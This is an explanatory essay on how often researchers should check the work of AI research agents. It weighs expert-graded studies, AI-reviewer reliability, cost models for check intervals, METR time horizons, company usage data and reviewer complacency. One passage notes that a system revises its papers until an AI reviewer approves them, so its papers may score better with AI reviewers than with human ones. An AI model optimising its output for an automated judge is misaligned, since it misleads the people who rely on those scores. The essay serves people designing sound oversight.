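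### What happened when experts judged an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model usage and paid GPU time.

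The authors gave the agents' papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but made little progress on the research questions. A repeat of one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

The agents began with reasonable ideas, which the authors said resembled their own early approaches. But one agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after quick tests on small or artificial data sets, and neither used half of its model budget. The agents in ResearchGym similarly settled on their first approach.

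People stepped in three times, to fix a software bug, to give the agents another day and to ask for a more readable draft, but never to advise on the research. AI reviewers gave the agents plenty of criticism, including many of the points the authors later made. But the reviewers listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A researcher could have told the agents which flaw was fatal. No one ran a steered version, so it is unknown whether that would have rescued the papers.

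The authors also had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers, which could have made them harsher. That probably doesn't explain the result, since the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance either.

### What else differs between the studies

The studies differ in much more than the amount of steering:

| Study | What people contributed | Who judged the result | Could a program score the task? |
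|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | One generic request after the loop ended | Online participants | Yes, though imperfectly |
| Zhang and colleagues | Recorded preferences, through a program | Simulation | Yes |
| Bianchi and colleagues | From almost nothing to most of the work | AI reviewers, then a human expert | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Benchmarks, and in some runs one starting idea | Benchmarks | Yes |
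| Nam and colleagues | A published paper to improve on | Benchmarks and AI reviewers | Partly |
| Fujimura | Instructions revised between earlier runs | AI reviewers | No |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The research question | Authors of the original papers | No |

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which rated ScientistTwo's papers so highly, also recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that Kirgis and colleagues' experts rejected. It was the most lenient of the review tools that the agents in that study used. ScientistTwo also revises each paper until an internal AI reviewer approves it, so its papers may score better with AI reviewers than with human ones.

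AI reviewers also disagree with each other. At Agents4Science, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average score of 4.23 out of 6, and GPT-5 gave 2.30. On the papers that a human expert also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the expert's by 2.73 points on average and GPT-5's by 0.91.

Some evidence favors AI reviewers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer predicted which papers a conference accepted with a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so guessing gives 50%. Neither figure is high, and the two come from different sets of papers. People also wrote those papers, so the result may not carry over to papers by agents, which can read well but rest on a bad experiment.

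*MLReplicate* (2026) tested six research systems. An automated process accepted 10 of 37 papers, five of them by Agent Laboratory, but human reviewers were much more critical of those ten. Some of this difference is expected, because papers picked for high scores from one judge usually get lower scores from the next. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers.

**Unequal compute.** Chen and colleagues scored roughly 150 methods for each fault, and they note that picking the best of many noisy scores makes the agents look better than they are. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the top one would score about 2.6 standard deviations above average. In Prolific's test, the steered session had the advantage because it could build on all of the loop's results. A fair comparison would give both versions the same total budget, including the researcher's time.

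**The skill of the person steering.** Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a theorist who wrote up a proof with Gemini 3 Pro, spotting missing earlier work and correcting a false assumption. They think the same process would probably have failed without that expertise. By contrast, Prolific says anyone with experience of running agents could have written its request. A researcher can't use an average over people with such different skills to judge whether her own steering helps.

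Most of the favourable results for autonomy come from tasks for which someone had already defined a numerical score. This is partly because researchers need a score to compare many runs easily, so the easiest studies to carry out are also the ones that most favour agents working alone. Even on these tasks, the score can mislead. Prolific's loop rated its own best recipe below the untrained model, while people slightly preferred the recipe, though that preference could be due to chance.

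### When a person makes the result worse

Steering could also do harm. Emami and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks and in cases where the AI alone beat the person alone. Combinations did better when the person was the stronger partner and in tasks that involved creating something.

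Suppose an agent and a researcher each choose between two plans. The agent picks the better plan 80% of the time, the researcher picks it 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They both pick the better plan 56% of the time and disagree 38% of the time. If she overrules the agent whenever they disagree, they end up with the better plan only 70% of the time, which is worse than leaving the agent alone. To beat the agent's 80%, she has to choose correctly in more than 63% of their disagreements. If she does so in 75% of them, they end up with the better plan about 85% of the time.

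The researcher needs to know when the agent is likely to be right, as well as what she would choose herself. That is easier when the agent gives its evidence before its recommendation, and when she has seen how its earlier choices turned out. The kind of decision also matters. On a problem with a good automatic score, the agent can try more options than she can think of, and her hints may get in the way, as hints did in Cheng and colleagues' transaction-ordering problem. She is more likely to be the better judge of whether a result matters or whether a failed idea deserves a better test.

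Stopping to ask can also interfere with the work. Emami and colleagues tested an agent running GPT-5 mini on ten research tasks. It scored 0.39 when it had no way to ask questions and 0.24 when it had to ask before every action. The software replied to every question with a standard message to continue, so the drop reflects the interruptions without any benefit from a person's answers. With only ten tasks, the size of the drop is uncertain.

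### Letting agents screen and people finish

One way to combine steering with unsupervised runs is to let agents try many directions alone, then have a researcher steer the most promising one to a finished result. Lange and colleagues built The Agentic Scientist to work either alone or with researchers, because they find that agents alone stay close to familiar ideas and pursue nearby improvements. Working alone, the system designed an optimization method that matched or beat CMA-ES, a standard method, on 5 of 7 unseen control tasks. Working with people, an early version helped produce a paper that an artificial life conference accepted after limited human editing. Chen and colleagues similarly favour having agents find promising methods and people refine them.

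Nobody has compared this arrangement with either pure form at equal cost, but its savings are easy to estimate. Suppose the researcher in the data job has eight versions of the filter to compare. Testing each one properly means training three models on each filtered text and three on the original. That is 27 models at two hours each, or 54 hours and $2,160. If the agent first trains one model on each text, it needs nine models and 18 hours. It then trains two more on the original and on each of the two best filtered texts, which adds six models and 12 hours. The total is 30 hours, or $1,200.

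The saving comes with a risk of picking the wrong filter. Suppose the filters' true effects have a standard deviation of one point, and the error in a single comparison also has a standard deviation of one point. The filter that looks best out of eight will be about one point better than average, while a perfect test would find one about 1.4 points better. Carrying two or three filters forward instead of one recovers some of the difference.

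Screening also helps less if the ideas resemble each other. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four companies to propose new hypotheses that extended published papers. For materials science papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to only 2.9 distinct ones by their measure of diversity. Taking one from each of ten models raised this to 3.6. If the eight filters were only three different ideas, the best-looking one would be about 0.6 points better than average instead of one point. A researcher can probably increase the variety more by adding two ideas of her own than by asking another model for ten.

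One error can also spoil the whole screen. If the agent sets the wrong training length, the error affects all nine models and wastes 18 hours of training. If she is sure to catch such an error, a $20 check before the launch pays for itself when the chance of one is at least 2.8%. Steering is therefore useful at the start of a screen as well as at the end.

The screen needs a score to rank candidates by, and many research questions don't have one. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study discarded good candidates on weak evidence, so letting them screen more directions would mostly produce more discarded ideas. In such cases the researcher should read the rejected ideas as well as the winner, and ask what test each one failed. Prolific's loop had logged the idea that later worked, and the researcher could have found it there after the tenth experiment.

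## How does the best interval change as agents become more reliable?

An agent that makes fewer errors needs fewer checks, but its best check interval grows more slowly than its reliability. The square-root rule sets the interval at √(c/(λw)), so an agent that makes a quarter as many errors per hour can run only twice as long between checks.

### The data job at three error rates

The sixteen-hour job has so far had an error rate of 0.05 per hour. Suppose an older agent makes four times as many errors and a newer one a quarter as many, while an hour of running still costs $40 and a check $20:

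| Errors per hour | Best interval by the rule | Chance that a check finds an error | Cost of the best schedule | Cost of end review | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 hours | 27% | $1,149 | $16,191 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 hours | 15% | $868 | $1,469 | 1.7 |
| 0.0125 | 6.3 hours | 8% | $748 | $806 | 1.08 |

With the newest agent, end review costs only $58 more than the best schedule, which has three checks. A researcher who hates interruptions could reasonably pay that.

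She won't know exactly when the error rate has fallen, but being slow to notice costs her little. If she keeps checking five times after the rate has dropped to 0.0125, the job costs $770, which is $22 more than it needs to. Cutting back to three checks loses her $46 if the rate is still 0.05, and $885 if the rate on this job is really 0.2.

Most checks on a reliable agent find no errors, even at the best interval. With the newest agent, about one check in thirteen finds an error. A long series of checks that find nothing is therefore weak evidence that the checks are too frequent.

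### Longer jobs and more expensive hours

Researchers usually give a better agent bigger jobs. Suppose the error rate falls from 0.05 to 0.0125 and the researcher hands over a 64-hour job instead of a 16-hour one. She now checks every 6.3 hours, half as often as before, but makes ten checks per job instead of five.

Reviewing only at the end also becomes a worse choice again, costing about $5,742, or 1.9 times the $2,990 for ten checks. The longer job has the same 0.8 expected errors as the original, but each failed attempt wastes four times as much. At two minutes per hour of agent run time, she also spends over two hours reading about a 64-hour job, however few errors it contains.

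A higher hourly running cost, w, can also cancel the gain. If better agents run larger experiments and w rises from $40 to $160, the best interval at an error rate of 0.0125 goes back to 3.2 hours. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of model time, at the prices customers pay, rose from more than $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October (*Research acceleration*, 2026, and its November update). These totals cover all of a researcher's agents, so part of the rise may come from running more of them at once, which doesn't change w for any single run.

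Speed matters because λ is measured in errors per hour of running. If a new agent makes half as many errors per decision but decides twice as fast, λ stays the same and so does the best interval.

These effects make it hard to forecast check intervals from progress in AI. METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. If error rates halved each time the horizon doubled and nothing else changed, the best interval would take twice as long to double as the horizon, or about six to fourteen months.

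### Does the error rate stay constant?

The rule assumes that the failure rate, λ, is the same in every hour of a run. Under this assumption, which Ord's half-life model also makes, an agent's 50% horizon is 0.693/λ and its 80% horizon is 0.223/λ, so the first is about 3.1 times as long as the second for any λ.

Claude Opus 4.5's results were far from what a constant failure rate predicts. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, almost eleven times its 80% horizon of 27 minutes. With a constant rate, the 80% horizon would have been about an hour and a half, and the ratio about three. The measurement is noisy, and METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours, but even the low end is four times 27 minutes.

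A ratio this large means that the agent fails more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant rate predicts. In a simple model of this, the expected number of failures grows as t^k instead of in proportion to t. A ratio of eleven gives a k of about 0.48. A task four times as long then has about twice as many expected failures, and about half of the failures expected in a task come in its first quarter.

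OpenAI's records of its own researchers' tasks fit the same curve. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant failure rate, success on the longer tasks would have been 46% squared, or 21%. The curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.5 predicts 34%. In March, the success rates were 23% and 13%, and the curve predicts 13% for the longer tasks. The close match may be partly luck, since the two organisations used different tasks and judged success differently. Researchers may also give agents long tasks only when they expect the agents to succeed.

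Zhao showed that we can't tell from METR's curves whether the risk of error falls during a run or some tasks suit the agent better than others. An early check makes sense in either case. If the risk falls, errors are concentrated near the start.

If the tasks differ instead, the researcher can use the checks to judge which kind she has. Suppose the agent makes 0.0125 errors an hour on half of her jobs and 0.2 an hour on the other half. The average rate is about 0.11, so she should first check after 2.2 hours. If she finds an error, the odds are about thirteen to one that the job has the higher error rate, and she should either check every 1.6 hours or do the work herself. If she has found no errors after sixteen hours of a longer job, the chance that it has the lower rate has risen to 95%, and she can wait 4.8 hours between checks, although the agent hasn't improved.

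### What the latest time horizons can tell a researcher

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In March, it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. In the title of the newest update, Kinniment and colleagues say that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

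Even if the 16-hour figure is right, an agent can't necessarily run safely for 16 hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, the figure implies about 0.043 failures per hour of human work. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would fail about 0.22 times per hour of running time, and at the prices used for the data job, the best interval would be about an hour and a half. The agent could do seven or eight hours of human work in that time, so the researcher would have a lot to read at each check.

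The horizon also shrinks quickly when a task needs higher reliability. If the agent fails at a constant rate, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would mean a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. Short tasks are also a weak guide because, as Fithian found, length hardly affects difficulty between two and thirty minutes. A small change in the success rate can therefore move an 80% horizon a long way.

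Agents can handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a newsletter post from November 2026, Naam compares METR-style forecasts with data that Google and OpenAI have published about their own staff. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He estimates that forecasts based on benchmark scores are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

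Part of this gap comes from how METR defines a task's length. Its human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, and someone who knows the project could be perhaps ten times faster, by estimates Naam cites. Naam also compares the companies' figures with an extrapolation from another index, not with a horizon that METR measured. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours on METR's chart, which is still fifteen times the OpenAI figure. A researcher choosing an interval should therefore trust her own record of errors over any published horizon.

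Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. Newsroom America attributes much of the recent gain to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. It works well where a program can check the answer, as in coding and maths, but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. In METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Error rates may therefore fall faster for the code in a research project than for the judgement.

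### How long people let agents run

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period studied, but the longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic suggests that new users and a return to ordinary work after the holidays may explain the fall.

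Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself judged how hard each task was and whether the attempt succeeded.

People also changed how they supervise. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Instead of approving each action, they stepped in when something looked wrong. Some of this may reflect harder tasks or the default settings, which make every new user approve each action.

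These figures cover interactive sessions with one company's product, mostly for software engineering, and end in early 2026. Anthropic couldn't see how people use other companies' agents. It also couldn't link separate requests from customers who build their own agents on its models, so it has no run lengths for those agents.

OpenAI's measurements are closer to research. In its September report, OpenAI found that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a human four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and groups with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

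The intervention figure doesn't show how many of those tasks needed help. Someone watching may correct a run that would have recovered by itself, or add a new request partway through. The figure also covers only successes, so it can't show how often an intervention failed to rescue a run.

OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) works this out as 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight hours of human work, added up over all agents running at once, including those started by other agents. The figure doesn't mean that research goes 3.1 times as fast. It also doesn't show how long any one agent ran between checks, since three agents that each stop every ten minutes would produce about the same figure as one that runs all day and night.

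METR's review of Anthropic is still the fullest outside look inside a company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found researchers using the models mainly as assistants, and saw signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger part. Some employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to twelve times faster, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the findings.

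### Do people give agents too little freedom?

Anthropic concludes from three pieces of evidence that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so something other than ability was limiting their length. Anthropic's staff intervened less while getting better results. And METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours with a 50% success rate, while the longest turns lasted only about 42 minutes.

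The last comparison is the weakest, and Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. METR's five hours are the time a person would need for the task. At six times a person's speed, the agent would finish in fifty minutes, close to the longest turns that Anthropic saw. The agent also fails half the time on tasks of that length, in a test where failure has no consequences, and few researchers would want to delegate on those terms.

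The smooth growth is better evidence, because it suggests that people extend trust gradually as they gain experience. But the product was improving at the same time, and its users were taking on more ambitious tasks. The fall in interventions doesn't show that people are still too cautious, because a better agent needs fewer corrections and people who were adjusting properly would also intervene less. Anthropic also has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells the agent and benefits when people use it more.

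Some researchers probably check too often out of habit. The calculation shows that this habit wastes little when the interval is already a few hours. It wastes far more when someone approves every action of an agent that rarely errs, and Anthropic's advice against rules that require such approval is sound. Switching from approving every action to checking every hour or two is much safer than switching from checking every few hours to reviewing only at the end.

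### Rare errors and the motive to look

As an agent becomes more reliable, the person checking it can become complacent. This complacency, which Parasuraman and Manzey described, lowers q, the chance that a check catches an error, and so changes the best interval.

Suppose the researcher catches 90% of errors when the agent makes 0.05 errors per hour. Her best interval is √(cq/(λw)), or 3 hours. The error rate then falls to 0.0125 per hour, but she has grown used to good work and now catches only 45% of errors. Her best interval rises to 4.2 hours, instead of the 6 hours it would be if she still caught 90%. With checks at about those intervals, the share of accepted reports that contain an error rises from about 2% to more than 5%, even though the agent makes a quarter as many errors.

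Nobody has measured how quickly q falls for people who check research agents, so the 45% is only an illustration. A group could measure it by occasionally planting a known mistake in an agent's work and checking whether the reviewer notices. This would also give reviewers more reason to look.

People also have less incentive to check agents as the agents become more reliable. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, people who check a reliable system spend effort on work that is almost always right, so an employer has to pay them more and more to stay careful.

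The bonus needed to motivate a reviewer grows as errors become rarer. Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus when the result is right, and a proper check takes $20 worth of effort. The check helps only if there is an error to find. If one result in five has an error, the bonus must be at least $100 to make checking worthwhile. At one in twenty it must be $400, and at one in a hundred, $2,000. An employer may then decide to rely on the AI alone and accept its occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

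A researcher who checks an agent on her own project suffers from its errors, so the paradox applies to her less than to an assistant who checks runs for someone else. Her motive to check can still fade, particularly if errors surface months later or in another group's work. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, on work by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, describes a similar risk in other jobs, such as investors looking less hard for alternatives when an AI system has too much authority.

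Bastani and Cachon's work also points to a remedy: prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people can concentrate on the weak ones. OpenAI's November figures suggest that research agents already have this pattern. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. This is another reason to check the launch in the data job and let the training run unchecked.

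### Decisions that stay with the researcher

Some checks exist because only the researcher can decide something, and a more reliable agent doesn't remove them. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, builds a model around this idea. A task consists of E decisions, and a fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't infer what the person wants from what it already knows. Human effort is the sum of four parts: stating what is wanted, verifying the output, correcting errors and dividing up the work. Each part grows in proportion to E, so the total is

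H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c terms are the effort per decision of verifying, correcting and dividing up the work. Better agents shrink these terms, but twice the task still takes twice the human effort.

In Liang's simulations, with 30% of decisions novel, an ordinary agent needed 0.84 units of human effort per decision and a much more capable one needed 0.36. Telling the agent what was wanted took 0.30 units for both, while all other effort fell from 0.54 to 0.06. Most of the remaining effort therefore went into decisions the better agent couldn't make.

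The proportional growth is built into the assumptions, as Liang admits, and the simulations only confirm that the model behaves as its equations imply. The evidence from real work comes mostly from 2025 tools. Liang also writes that agents will need human checks only logarithmically less often as they improve, which doesn't match the paper's formula. To keep each stretch of work at least 80% likely to be error-free, a person must check every 22 steps if 99% of steps succeed and every 223 steps if 99.9% do, so a tenfold drop in errors allows about a tenfold drop in checks.

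For the data job, this 80% target would allow 4.5 hours between checks at an error rate of 0.05 and almost 18 hours at 0.0125, while the square-root rule allows 3.2 and 6.3 hours. The two differ because a fixed target ignores how much work a failure destroys. An error in an 18-hour stretch wastes four times as much work as one in a 4.5-hour stretch, so a researcher who pays for the reruns should lengthen her interval by less than the target suggests.

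Novel decisions also limit the interval. Suppose that of the 0.05 errors per hour in the data job, 0.04 are slips that a better agent would avoid, and 0.01 come from choices that depend on what the researcher wants. If the agent makes a quarter as many slips, the total rate falls to 0.02 and the best interval is 5 hours, instead of the 6.3 hours it would be if all errors fell to a quarter. If the agent never slips, the best interval is about 7 hours, and greater capability doesn't lengthen it further.

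The limit can change, though. The agent in the overnight story didn't know the group's rule about equal token counts, but once the rule is in the instructions, that decision won't be new on the next job. One such sentence can settle many later decisions, so human effort could grow more slowly than the task. Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail if an agent learns during a task. Exploratory research has the opposite effect, because the researcher often forms her preferences in response to results. OpenAI's September data suggest that people still make such decisions themselves, since high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what its researchers' agents wrote.

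### Lengthening the interval on evidence

To be 95% confident that an agent makes fewer than 0.0125 errors an hour, a researcher needs about 240 hours of agent work, or fifteen data jobs in a row, without finding an error. This holds only if her checks would have caught any error. At the average rate of agent use that OpenAI reported for August, one person's agents run 240 hours in about ten working days, but nobody could check all of that work closely.

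An old model's record only partly applies to a new one, which may fail in different places. Since extra checks take little time at these intervals, the researcher can start a new model at the old interval and lengthen it in steps, separately for each kind of work. Twenty clean overnight training runs justify leaving the next one alone, but they are very weak evidence that the agent can be trusted to choose what to train.
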